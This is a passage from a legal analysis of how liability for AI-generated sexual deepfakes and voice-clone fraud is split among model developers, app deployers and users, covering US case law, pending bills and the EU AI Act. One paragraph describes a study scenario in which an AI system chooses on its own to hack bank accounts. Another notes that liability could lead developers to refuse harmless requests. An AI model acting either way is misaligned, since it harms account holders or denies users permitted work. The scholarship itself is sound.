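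Under the Restatement's commentary, a component supplier takes a substantial part in the integration if it helps redesign the product to fit the component or plays a large role in choosing which component to use. Building a part to the buyer's specifications does not count, nor does technical advice alone. A model developer would therefore probably be taking a substantial part if its engineers helped an app company tune the model to make more revealing pictures, but probably not if it only answered the company's support questions.

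### Later changes, and sellers who designed nothing

Developers will often argue that someone downstream changed the model. The Tennessee statute in *Davis* protects a manufacturer if its product was safe when it left the manufacturer's control and a later, "unforeseeable" alteration made it dangerous. New York's courts are more generous to manufacturers. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a buyer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and the state's highest court rejected the design claim against the maker despite evidence that the maker knew about the alteration. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), the same court allowed a claim over a forklift with a removable overhead guard, because a jury could find that the maker had intended the forklift to be usable without it. A developer can therefore rely on *Robinson* if its safeguard takes real work to defeat, but if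 it supplies a way to switch the safeguard off, it has to show why *Lopez* doesn't apply.

European regulators also consider the size of a change. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that under the EU AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, but most image generators are not high-risk. For general-purpose models, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest treating a modifier as a provider if the change takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Because this threshold measures computing power rather than danger, the 15-minute adaptation to one person's face that Hawkins and colleagues described would fall far below it.

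Some sellers neither design nor change the product, such as companies that only resell access to someone else's model. American courts traditionally held every commercial seller of a defective product strictly liable, partly so that the victim had someone within reach to sue. Many states now exempt sellers who did not make the product from strict liability, but not from liability for their own carelessness. The exemption often does not apply if the seller altered the product, or if the manufacturer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. If a company sells another firm's product as its own, Section 14 of the Restatement treats it as the manufacturer, much as the EU directive does.

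### Which company made the decisive choice

A court can often use an experiment to determine whether the developer's design or the app company's changes led to a harmful image. An expert runs the same photograph and request through the developer's original model and the app company's version, many times because the results vary. If the original refuses and the app's version complies, the app company's change was decisive. If both comply, the developer's design was probably a cause as well. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) warns that connecting a harmful output to a specific design choice takes expertise and, ideally, access to proprietary systems. The comparison avoids part of that problem because it doesn't require an explanation of why the model complied. But the claimant still needs access to both versions, which the companies must have kept.

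If an app company fine-tunes a general image model on pornography until it can undress people in photos, and the original model could not do this, the app company made the decisive choice. But if the developer ran the fine-tuning on its own servers and accepted a training set full of pornography, it may also have taken a substantial part in integrating the model into the app. The developer would argue that it only provided a technical service.

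System instructions are text that the app company adds to every request, for example to tell the model to act as a fashion photographer. An app company that uses them to allow nudity makes the decisive choice about its own app, but the developer decides how far they can override the model's safeguards. If one added sentence is enough to make the model produce fake nude images of strangers, the safeguard was weak and the developer shares the blame.

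A permissive mode is a setting that makes the model refuse fewer requests. If an app company turns the mode on for its intended use, the developer made the decisive choice by building it. But if the developer offered the mode only for drawings of invented adults and the app company connected it to uploaded photographs, the app company made the decisive choice.

If the app company removes a separate filter to save money or speed up the service, it makes the decisive choice, as did whoever arranged the production line around a disabled light curtain. The developer bears more responsibility if it runs the model and can see that the filter is gone.

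Failing to handle complaints is different because fixing it requires no design change. The app company is usually responsible, since it receives the complaints and decides whether to answer them. Responsibility shifts to the developer if the app company forwards the reports and only the developer can block the prompts that users have found to produce harmful images. The claim is for negligence, so it is limited to harm caused by the lack of a complaint system. Such a system might have stopped an account from making fifty more pictures of a woman, though it could not have prevented the first.

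### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could replace much of this case law with one federal rule. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, which Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let individuals, state attorneys general and the federal government sue over AI systems. PolicyRisk, which tracks legislation, records two more sponsors in March 2026 but no roll-call votes, and in August it still listed the bill only as introduced. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

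Under the bill, a developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or breaking an express promise about its product. It would also be strictly liable for supplying a product that was unreasonably dangerous in foreseeable use or misuse. Someone suing over a design would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative existed, but not if the design was "manifestly unreasonable", an exception that fits nudification apps well. The bill also counts reputational injury, financial loss and some emotional distress as harm, which would remove many of the obstacles that fraud victims and people depicted in AI-generated media face under state law.

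The bill defines a deployer as anyone who uses or operates an AI system, which covers both an app company and a person typing a request. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or caused the harm by intentionally misusing it. A substantial modification is a deliberate change to the system's purpose, function or design that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated.

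| What the app company did | Its position under the bill |
|---|---|
| Offered the model unchanged, and a solvent developer is in the case | The court must dismiss the claim against it if it asks |
| Offered the model unchanged, but the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach | Liable to the same extent as the developer would have been |
| Retrained the model for nudity in a way the developer could not have anticipated | Liable as a developer |
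| Switched on a permissive mode for the use the developer intended | Probably not liable |
| Ignored victims' complaints | Probably not liable under the bill, though state negligence law may still apply |

The definition of modification is awkward because the more predictable it is that app companies will remove a filter, the less likely it is that removing it will count as a substantial modification. If it doesn't count, the claimant would have to prove intentional misuse or rely on the developer's liability for a foreseeable danger. The rule on shared fault is also muddled because it makes each company "jointly and severally liable" but only for the portion of the harm it caused. Joint and several liability normally lets the victim collect the full amount from either company, so Congress would need to choose between the two rules.

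Two later federal drafts also deal with developers. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes the Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft that would impose a duty of care on developers and deployers. Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm caused by AI agents, though an ordinary image generator may not count as an agent.

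### Colorado's relative-fault rule

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires courts to divide fault between an automated system's developer and its deployer, meaning a business that uses the system. The rule applies only to discrimination suits over decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care, education and government services that the system influenced, so a woman depicted in a fake nude could not use it. If a hiring program rejected older applicants, a court might assign 30 percent of the fault to its developer and 70 percent to the employer. The statute creates no new joint and several liability. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the governor signed it on May 14, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it.

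Legislators might still want to copy the Colorado law for synthetic media, but its limit on developer liability would work badly there. A Colorado developer is liable only if the business used the system in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. Developers whose terms forbid sexual pictures of real people would argue that every such picture came from an unintended use. The AI LEAD Act's test of foreseeable misuse suits deepfakes much better, because a developer cannot avoid it by adding a sentence to its terms.

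### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to prevent such accidents, which lowers the combined cost of accidents and prevention to society.

The developer will often be best placed to provide a safeguard that every app needs. Suppose that 40 apps use one image model. Each could build its own nudity filter for $50,000, for a total of $2 million, or the developer could build one into the model for $500,000. The developer's filter is cheaper overall as long as more than ten apps use the model. The developer also knows more about the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a template bill that a nonprofit concerned with AI risks wrote for state legislatures,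 would declare that frontier developers have "functionally exclusive access" to the design choices, training data and test results that determine whether a model is safe.

The case for holding the app company responsible is that it knows how the model is being used. It knows whether its customers are dermatologists or teenagers, can see who opened an account, and receives victims' complaints. A developer that had to pay for every app's mistakes would probably apply the strictest filter to everyone, and the dermatologists would lose a useful tool. A company that already verifies its customers may also be able to check consent for cloned voices at little cost.

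*AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) applies component-supplier law to AI. It proposes that courts consider the companies' relative expertise, the stage at which a safeguard is most efficient, the context of use, the foreseeability of the risk and each company's part in the harm. Under these factors, different companies will often be responsible for different safeguards in a deepfake case.

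Sharing liability can also leave neither company with enough reason to prevent harm. Suppose a filter costs $60,000 and would prevent $100,000 of harm. If each company expects to pay half the damages, each would save only $50,000 by installing the filter, so neither does. They could agree to split the cost, but only if they know about each other. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes earlier research on an "accountability horizon", which means that companies can see little of a supply chain beyond their own contractual partners. A developer that sells through a reseller may not know that a particular app exists.

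Assigning each safeguard to the company that controls it would close most of this gap. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes this for the layers of an AI system, and adds that a company should not be responsible for layers it cannot control just because it is named as the system's owner. Similarly, Reed and colleagues would consider each company's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. Under this approach, the developer would be responsible for the model's basic refusals, and the app company for its accounts, settings and complaint handling. Neither should be able to defend itself by saying that it relied on the other's safeguard unless it had checked that the safeguard worked.

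The claimant may still be unable to prove who controlled what. *Where Intention Goes* suggests borrowing from the US law on cleaning up toxic waste, which puts the burden of disproving responsibility on the companies that contributed. That seems fair here, since the companies have the logs and contracts.

### Publishing the weights

A developer that publishes its model's weights, or trained parameters, gives up most of the control that these arguments assume, but it often keeps its knowledge of the training data to itself. Lee and colleagues point out that many models described as open-source come with no information about that data. An app company that downloads one cannot check how much pornography the model learned from, so only the developer could have dealt with the problem at its source.

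Supporters of open release value it for privacy and independent research, and because it helps small companies compete with large ones. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended that the government monitor open-weight models instead of restricting them. It asked what risk these models add beyond that of closed models and older technology. For sexual deepfakes, the added risk is fairly clear, because users can remove a downloaded model's filter. But a developer can release a model trained on filtered data and keep most of the benefits of open release.

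*Where Intention Goes* argues that when a downstream party removes the safeguards, the developer should bear less liability and the deployer or user more. Its example is a model that customers access through the developer's servers. The developer of such a model might notice the removal and cut the customer off, so its liability should be reduced only a little if it ignored the signs. An open-weight developer cannot detect the removal, but it can predict before release that people will remove the safeguards.

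Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, a developer would escape liability only by proving that someone else's "substantial alteration" caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning would not count, nor would any change the developer should have known that releasing the model would enable. Anyone who made a substantial alteration would be treated as the manufacturer for the harm it caused.

The bill would also make courts consider what the developer did before release: whether sufficiently independent testers tried to remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, whether the developer recorded its results and its reasons for releasing the model despite known risks, and whether it told downstream companies about the remaining dangers. The developer would have to keep the records for at least six years. If it could not produce them, the court could assume that the missing evidence was unfavorable to the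 developer.

For an image model, such a test might involve a few hundred pictures and a home computer. If the testers restored the model's ability to make nude pictures of real people in an afternoon, releasing the model anyway would look reckless. But many good image models might fail this test. A rule against releasing them would amount to a ban on capable open image models, and might push development towards anonymous groups that nobody can sue. A more reasonable duty would require the developer to filter its data, try to break its own safeguards, fix what it reasonably can and disclose the failures that remain.

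The bill might not cover the models that matter most here. It applies to models that can perform tasks in at least two areas of human thought and could cause grave harm, such as death or severe psychological injury, if they ran without meaningful human control. A general chatbot that also generates images would probably qualify, but a stand-alone image model of the kind people fine-tune at home may well not.

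### Contracts between the companies

An indemnity is a promise to cover somebody else's losses. Suppose a court orders a developer to pay a depicted person $200,000, and the app company has promised to indemnify the developer. The depicted person still collects from the developer, because a contract she never signed cannot reduce her rights. The developer then claims the $200,000 from the app company. If the app company has no money, the developer bears the loss despite the indemnity.

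Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, treat the split between developer and deployer as largely a matter for contract law, since both are probably corporations that can negotiate before the harm or during a settlement. They give the example of Microsoft using OpenAI's model in its Bing chatbot. But a small app company that accepts a developer's standard terms does not negotiate them, and when a model's weights are open, the only agreement between developer and deployer may be a public licence. The Future of Life Institute asserts that frontier developers routinely use contracts to shift liability to companies that have limited ability to test the model.

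Its bill would void any promise by a company in the supply chain to indemnify a frontier developer for liability under the bill, but a developer could still indemnify its customers. Colorado's statute voids clauses that protect a developer or deployer from the cost of its own discrimination, with an exception for developers when businesses use their systems in unintended ways. It still allows insurance. The AI LEAD Act would bar developers from unreasonably limiting their liability by contract. It would also let an app company held liable in a developer's place recover its payment and legal costs from the developer. The app company may recover little, because it is held liable in this way only when the developer is insolvent or otherwise out of reach.

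A complete ban on indemnities would be too blunt. An app company that promises to check consent, and to reimburse the developer if it doesn't, has a good reason to check. Indemnities are harmful when they make the app company pay for flaws that only the developer could have found. Claimants' lawyers should ask for these contracts early, because a clause about who pays for sexual deepfakes is good evidence that both companies expected them.

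## Weighing the user's misuse and dividing the damages

An indemnity determines whether the developer or the deployer pays, but both companies will tell the jury to blame the user who requested the fake. The user usually deserves most of the blame. But if the user's fault released the companies from liability, many victims would collect nothing, because the user is often anonymous, abroad or unable to pay.

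### The user's own torts

A man who makes a nude picture of a colleague and sends it round the office may commit several torts at once. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues list defamation, false light and intentional infliction of emotional distress. In many states, a private person suing for defamation only has to show that the defendant was careless about the truth. A public figure has to meet the stricter test that the Supreme Court applied in *Hustler v. Falwell*, but someone who made the fake can hardly deny knowing it was false. False light covers publicity that presents a person in a false and highly offensive way, even if it does not damage her reputation. Some states, including New York and Texas, do not recognise false light. Someone who uses a cloned voice to get money commits fraud.

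The victim does not have to prove a defect for any of these claims, and the limits on recovery for carelessly caused distress do not apply when the user caused it on purpose. The hard part is finding him and making him pay. She can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court to order a website or internet provider to identify him, but this costs money and may lead only to a foreign server. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues doubt that suits against users work, but acknowledge that the person who shares a fake is easier to find than the person who makes one, since sharing involves other people. In one school case, the victim knew whom to sue because the boy who posted sexual fakes of her in a Snapchat group was a classmate who had sent her a friend request and copied pictures from her private Instagram account.

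Even a defendant who has been identified may be unable to pay damages. Home insurance policies usually exclude deliberate harm, and many states cap what parents owe for their children's deliberate wrongs. But a judgment for wilful and malicious injury generally survives bankruptcy, so a teenager with no income now may still have to pay once he has a job. Companies can also pursue users, as xAI has done in a case covered in a later section, and criminal penalties may deter people who have no money to lose.

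### When the user's wrongdoing releases the company

The companies will argue that the user's act was a superseding cause, a later event that makes it unfair to hold an earlier wrongdoer responsible for the result. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), another person's deliberate crime is normally a superseding cause, unless the defendant should have realised that it was creating an opportunity for such a crime. The crime also does not relieve the defendant of responsibility if the likelihood of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless, as when a locksmith fits a useless lock and a burglar gets in.

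In *Stahlecker v. Ford* (2003), a tyre failed and left a young woman stranded at night, and a man found and murdered her. The Supreme Court of Nebraska held that his crime relieved the car and tyre makers of liability for her death. People want sound tyres to prevent crashes, and murder is a different kind of harm.

*Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998) arose from the Oklahoma City bombing. A federal appeals court held that, because of the bombers' crime, the company that had allegedly made the ammonium nitrate in the bomb was not liable. One reason was that few people could obtain the right ingredients, mix them properly and set off the explosion. The operator of a nudification app cannot rely on that reason, because almost anyone can upload a photograph to the app.

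Victims of the September 11 attacks did better against Boeing, arguing that stronger cockpit doors would have kept the hijackers out. In 2003 a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss the claim, though Boeing could still contest the facts. The judge reasoned that a takeover of the cockpit was the danger a secure door should prevent.

In *Maynard v. Snapchat* (2022), the Supreme Court of Georgia held that the duty to choose a reasonably safe design extends to foreseeable misuse, even if the misuse is deliberate and injures a stranger. A driver was allegedly using a Snapchat feature that displayed her speed when she hit another car at more than 100 miles an hour. The court rejected the lower court's ruling that Snapchat's maker had no duty to design against deliberate misuse by someone else, but it left causation for the lower courts. The driver had not set out to injure anyone, however,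 which makes her less culpable than someone who makes a fake nude.

On these authorities, a user who asks an image editor to undress a colleague should not break the causal chain if the alleged defect is a missing filter for that request. The company has a better argument if the user spent days defeating a strong filter, or if the harm was of a different kind. For example, a missing nudity filter would have nothing to do with an assault by a user who got into an office with a false identity card, which he made by copying another company's logo with a general image tool.

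A court can also reject a claim without considering causation, by ruling that the company owed the victim no duty. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) quotes a Restatement comment about cases where some customers will predictably abuse ordinary commerce. Courts have held, for instance, that car dealers need not check whether buyers have a driving licence. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. Holding the developer liable just because its model helped would discourage useful teaching. General-purpose models also have so many possible misuses that developers struggle to foresee them or insure against them.

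Ramakrishnan concludes that strict liability for all misuse would go much too far, but finds it indefensible to say that developers owe nothing. The law between those positions is unsettled. Sexual deepfakes are one of the easier cases, because developers have known about this misuse for years and can refuse such requests without shutting down the rest of the service. A voice tool that imitates anyone from a short clip is similar. A program that improves the grammar of a scammer's emails is much more like the programming tutor.

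### How far the gun analogy goes

Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues compare an AI company to someone who leaves a loaded gun in a playground and can be liable even though somebody else pulls the trigger. The comparison explains foreseeability well, but it assumes that the company was careless. Most gun makers sell lawfully to adults, and American courts have usually refused to hold them responsible for shootings. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that manufacturers had no duty to the victims to market handguns more carefully, partly because they had little control over the killers.

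Congress then gave the gun industry much stronger protection in the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005, which bars most suits over criminal misuse of guns. The Act allows some claims over a gun's design, but it treats a deliberate criminal shooting as the sole legal cause of the harm. In 2025 the US Supreme Court unanimously held that the Act barred Mexico's suit against American gun makers over weapons that reached drug cartels. Congress has passed nothing similar for AI, so rulings under the Act are of little help in deciding claims over an image generator.

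Control is an even more important difference. A gun maker no longer controls a pistol once it leaves the factory, but a company that runs an image editor on its own servers receives the photograph and the instruction, then makes the picture itself. The company is more like a gunsmith who fires the gun at a customer's request. The comparison to a gun maker fits the developer of an open-weight model better.

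Advertising can also connect a seller to a crime. Families of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School alleged that Remington had promoted its rifle for assaults on other people. In 2019 Connecticut's highest court let that claim proceed under the state's unfair trade practices law, and the families settled for $73 million in 2022. A company that advertises an app for making fake nude images of women would find it even harder to argue that its customers' conduct was an unforeseeable crime.

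### Who owes the user's share?

If the companies remain liable, a jury in most states assigns a percentage of fault to each responsible party. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own percentage. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full damages from any one of them. Kennedys' *The consequences of being even 1% liable* warns that a company with a tiny share of the fault can owe the whole judgment. A defendant that pays more than its share can seek contribution, meaning repayment from the others, but they may have no money. Many states found this unfair to defendants, and Arizona abolished joint liability in most situations in 1987, as Mendelson describes in *Tort Reform*.

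Other states compromise. Texas generally imposes joint liability only on a defendant with more than half the fault, and Pennsylvania's threshold is 60 percent. Some states reallocate an uncollectible share among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. Nguyen and colleagues find this approach in statutes in Connecticut, Illinois and Oregon, among other places.

A deepfake case raises another problem, because the user usually acted on purpose while the companies were only careless. Law professor Ellen Bublick told the Pennsylvania General Assembly in the early 2000s that courts in nearly half the states had recently faced the question of whether to compare the two kinds of fault. Their answers have differed.

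Utah compares negligent and intentional fault when dividing damages. Its highest court held that the state's definition of fault covers any breach of legal duty, including an intentional tort, according to Attorney at Law Magazine's *An Answer to the Intentional Tortfeasor Question*. A careless company there can therefore pay less if part of the fault is assigned to the user.

In *Tegman v. Accident & Medical Investigations* (2003), Washington's Supreme Court held that negligent defendants are not jointly liable for the part of the damages caused by intentional wrongs. This rule can work when one person embezzles a client's money and another misses a filing deadline, because their harms can be separated. It is hard to apply to a single fake picture that exists only because a user requested it and no filter blocked it.

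Tennessee courts do not compare a careless defendant's fault with a deliberate wrongdoer's when the defendant's carelessness created the risk of the deliberate wrong. In *Turner v. Jordan* (1997), a violent patient attacked a nurse, who sued the psychiatrist for failing to protect her. The court reasoned that the psychiatrist should not be able to reduce his liability by pointing to the attack he had a duty to prevent.

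The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability* (2000) reaches a similar result in a different way. The American Law Institute wrote it because nearly every state had adopted some form of comparative fault. Under section 14, a defendant who failed to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional tort owes its own share of the damages plus the wrongdoer's, even in a state that otherwise uses several liability. Section 12 also makes a person who deliberately injures someone jointly liable.

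Section 14 closely fits a missing nudity filter, because the filter addresses the specific risk that users will digitally undress strangers. A company could reply that the rule grew out of cases about landlords, hotels and hospitals, which have a relationship with the people they fail to protect. But the section's wording depends on the duty and the risk, so a claimant who has already established that the company owed her a duty has answered most of that objection. The rest of the Restatement is less favorable to victims. Frank Vandall called it "a thinly veiled attempt" to achieve tort reform through judges in testimony to the same legislature.

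The user's absence from court may also matter. *I Am Not My Brother's Keeper* explains that until 2022, a company that was the only defendant in a Georgia case could not reduce its payment by blaming someone outside the lawsuit. A victim could therefore gain by suing one solvent company alone. Texas, however, lets a defendant assign fault even to an unidentified criminal. In states that allow this, a victim's lawyer has good reason to find the user, at least so that the companies' account of him can be challenged.

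The EU's Product Liability Directive is simpler and much more favourable to claimants. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can hold them jointly and severally liable. A company also cannot reduce its liability because a third party's act contributed to the damage along with the defect. The preamble gives the example of someone who exploits a security weakness. A user's misuse should therefore not reduce what the companies owe, as long as the tool was defective and the victim suffered damage that the Directive covers.

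### One loss of $100,000 under different rules

Suppose a woman loses $100,000 because of a fake nude. A jury assigns 70 percent of the fault to the user, 20 percent to the deployer and 10 percent to the model developer. The user cannot pay anything.

Under several liability, she collects $20,000 from the deployer and $10,000 from the developer, and does not recover the other $70,000. Under joint and several liability, she can collect all $100,000 from either company. Reallocation also gives her the full amount. The deployer has twice the developer's fault, so it pays two-thirds of the total, or $66,667, and the developer pays $33,333.

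| Rule | Most the deployer can owe her | Most the developer can owe her | Her total recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $20,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Joint liability only above 50 percent of the fault | $20,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Proportional reallocation | $66,667 | $33,333 | $100,000 |
| Several liability with section 14 | $90,000 | $80,000 | $100,000 |
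| California, if $80,000 of the loss is noneconomic | $36,000 | $28,000 | $44,000 |

The section 14 figures add the user's $70,000 to each company's own share. She still cannot collect more than her loss.

Under a threshold rule, a small change in the percentages can greatly change what a defendant owes. If the jury had put 51 percent of the fault on the deployer, the deployer could have owed her all of the damages. The result can also depend on whether a court would combine the shares of related defendants. In the Pennsylvania case *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), the jury put 19 percent of the fault on an employee and 45 percent on the employer. Because the employer was also liable for the employee's fault, the court added the two figures, and the total of 64 percent crossed the state's threshold. But an app company is not normally the developer's employer, so their shares would usually stay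 separate.

Gordon Rees Scully Mansukhani's *California Increases Potential Liability Exposure in Multi-Defendant Cases* explains that defendants in California are jointly liable for economic damages, such as therapy bills and lost wages, but only severally liable for noneconomic damages, such as humiliation. The difference is important for sexual deepfakes because most of the harm they cause may be noneconomic. In the table, the two companies are jointly liable for $20,000 of economic loss. The deployer also owes 20 percent of the other $80,000, and the developer owes 10 percent.

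California's highest court ruled in 2020 that people who commit intentional torts cannot use this rule to reduce what they owe. That does not help a victim whose abuser has no money, because a careless company can still use it. A bar did so in *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), where the jury put 75 percent of the fault on a man who had attacked a customer. The victim may do slightly better with strict product liability, because California courts have treated companies in one product's supply chain as jointly liable for each other's shares. Either company could then owe the full $44,000, which protects her if the other cannot pay.

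The victim's own fault can reduce these sums. Posting ordinary holiday photographs is not careless, and a judge should be reluctant to let a company argue that it is. The argument is more plausible against a fraud victim who sent money without calling back the relative who seemed to be asking for it. Most states would reduce that person's damages by a percentage, but Maryland and a few others traditionally bar a negligence claim if the claimant was even slightly at fault.

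### How mock jurors divide the blame

Jurors set these percentages, and some may want to blame the AI itself. The law does not allow this, because an AI system is not a legal person and has no money. In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues reported an experiment on how people reassign that blame when they cannot place it on the AI. They recruited 199 university-educated American adults online, and each judged two of four scenarios.

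In one scenario, a fan used several programs, one of them an AI tool, to clone an influencer's voice and make recordings in which she cried that she had been kidnapped. He posted them on a fan forum. A scammer whom the police never found played one to her husband, who sent $100,000 without calling her. The other scenarios concerned a diet plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business records.

In the first phase of the experiment, participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system. In the second, the researchers told them that an AI system could not bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. In the third, the researchers explained some of the rules for dividing damages, and a live calculator showed what each division would cost the parties.

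About 36 percent of participants put some blame on the AI in at least one scenario. Nguyen and colleagues used two measures of where that blame went next. If someone first assigned 10 percent to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI, the deployer should absorb all 15 points under the stricter measure, for a total of 55 percent. By that measure, blame moved to the victim, the user or both in 71 of 97 responses, or 73 percent. The other measure allows everyone's share to grow in proportion, which would give the deployer about 47 percent. By that measure, blame moved to the victim or user in 26 of 95 responses, or 27 percent.

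The lower figure is better evidence of bias, because the higher one depends on the contested legal position that a deployer should be responsible for everything its AI does. In the kidnapping scenario, participants also learned that there was no evidence the AI tool had made the recording used in the scam, so it was reasonable for them to shift blame away from the deployer.

Learning the financial consequences made little difference. Only 10 of 258 responses crossed a legal threshold after participants learned about it, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. One person raised the deployer's share from 10 percent to exactly 51, the point at which it would owe everything, and justified the change with an assumption that was not in the scenario. Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for careless deployers and users of generative AI, and infer that jurors would seldom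 invent fault to trigger it. They acknowledge that their proposal would not help when blame moves only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 responses.

The experiment covers only unintentional torts, so it is weak evidence of how jurors would treat deliberate abuse. The fan was seeking an audience rather than a ransom, and participants could not assign any fault to the scammer. Real jurors also hear evidence and argue with each other. If the verdict form listed a malicious user, they might well put most of the blame on him and have less reason to blame the AI.

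*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) provides some support for that guess. British and American participants read about an AI system that hacked into bank accounts, then rated the user's and the AI's blame from 0 to 100. When the user had ordered the hacking, the average ratings were 87 for the user and 47 for the AI. When he had asked only for money and the AI had chosen to hack, they were 50 and 74. In another of the paper's experiments, adding the developer to the story reduced how much people saw the user as the cause, but did not reduce how much they saw the AI as the cause.

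A request to undress a named colleague resembles the order to hack, while a request for a "fun beach picture" that produces a nude is more like the request for money. The comparison is rough because the story concerned theft and participants rated each party separately instead of dividing 100 percent among them. But it suggests that the exact wording of the prompt will be important evidence, and that companies' lawyers will want the jury to see it.

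### What each rule does to the companies' precautions

*Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability* points out that joint liability generally makes a claim more valuable than several liability does, and also changes how much care defendants take. Splitting damages between two companies can leave neither with enough reason to buy a filter, and the problem is worse when the user cannot pay. Suppose a $40,000 filter would have prevented the injury in the $100,000 example. Under several liability, even companies that agreed to share the cost would spend $40,000 to save $30,000. A court could find them both careless, and paying the damages would still cost them less than the filter. Under reallocation, the deployer alone would save $66,667, so it would have good reason to pay for the filter.

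Joint liability can also make developers too cautious. A developer with 1 percent of the fault might owe the whole loss, and might respond by refusing harmless requests or leaving a useful market. This is a reason to limit the rule, as section 14 does, to companies that failed to guard against the specific wrong that occurred. Ramakrishnan adds that the prospect of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing their models' risks. Courts can reduce that problem by asking what a reasonable developer would have found, so that a company gains less by not investigating.

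*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) models the choice between making the developer or the user liable. In the model, the AI is reliable with probability *p*, and otherwise gives a random answer that is right half the time. Its chance of being right is therefore (1 + *p*)/2, or 90 percent if *p* is 0.8. The developer can spend money to raise *p*. The user can pay to check the answer before doing something risky, but the check catches only some errors.

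Making users liable gives them the right incentives to check the AI's answer and to avoid risks that are not worth taking. But it gives the developer no reason to improve the AI, because users cannot see how much the developer has invested. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that user liability is preferable only when it leads users to check and their checking is important. Once the technology is accurate enough, they find developer liability better. They also consider a rule under which users who check escape liability, and find that user liability is then best in even fewer situations.

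The model suits a doctor who asks an AI for a diagnosis, or an advertising agency that might use a real person's face by accident, but not a malicious user. It assumes that users dislike causing harm, at least for the sake of their reputations, whereas a malicious user wants the harm and checks the picture to make sure it is convincing. Improving the AI's accuracy would increase the harm, because a more realistic fake is more damaging. The developer should instead invest in making the AI refuse the request, but the model does not include that kind of investment.

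Liability also cannot deter him much if he has nothing to lose. De Chiara and colleagues cite Hay and Spier (2005), who found that making users solely liable can work well if they can pay for the harm and can see how safe the product is. If users cannot pay, making the manufacturer cover the shortfall may be desirable. If the user in the example had $5,000, he would pay that first, and the companies would cover the remaining $65,000 of his share as well as their own $30,000. The companies would then have a reason to care whether their customers could pay for the damage they did, and to refuse the requests most likely to cause it.

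## Laws that ban tools or require safeguards before release

A damages claim helps a victim only after a fake has hurt her, and only if she can find a company able to pay and can prove that a safeguard would have protected her. Legislators can instead ban a tool or require safeguards before its release. The European Union and Minnesota both passed such laws in 2026. For general-purpose image tools, compliance with the EU's law depends on whether the company took good enough precautions. Minnesota's law lets the state fine a company whenever its tool digitally undresses someone, though a federal appeals court has put the law on hold.

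### What the EU now prohibits

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two entries to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists the AI practices that the EU bans. One of them, point (ba), covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing the person engaged in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. The consent must be for that particular picture or recording, so agreeing to pose for a holiday photograph is not enough.

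Point (bb) concerns systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material. It has no exception for consent, but it does not apply where national law gives someone a right to handle such material. *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) gives medical and scientific purposes as examples. The regulation's preamble adds police investigations and tests of a system's safeguards.

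On their own, these two points would ban almost every capable image tool, so Article 5(1a) narrows them. A provider may not release a system whose intended purpose is to make the prohibited material. This covers an app that advertises nudification, even if it has filters.

A provider of any other system breaks the rule only if two conditions are met. First, the system's design, training or features make the prohibited material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. Second, the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent that outcome and to correct observed or reported misuse. The regulation does not define "reproducible" by a failure rate. A regulator would presumably test for it by repeating similar requests many times, and a single nude among thousands of harmless results would probably not be enough to meet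 the first condition.

For deployers in the EU sense, such as businesses that use an image tool in their work, only the purpose matters. An advertising agency that makes ordinary posters does not break the rule, even if its tool has poor safeguards and accidentally produces a nude. A commercial pornographer who bypasses a good filter to digitally undress an actress does break it, although the filter's provider may not have.

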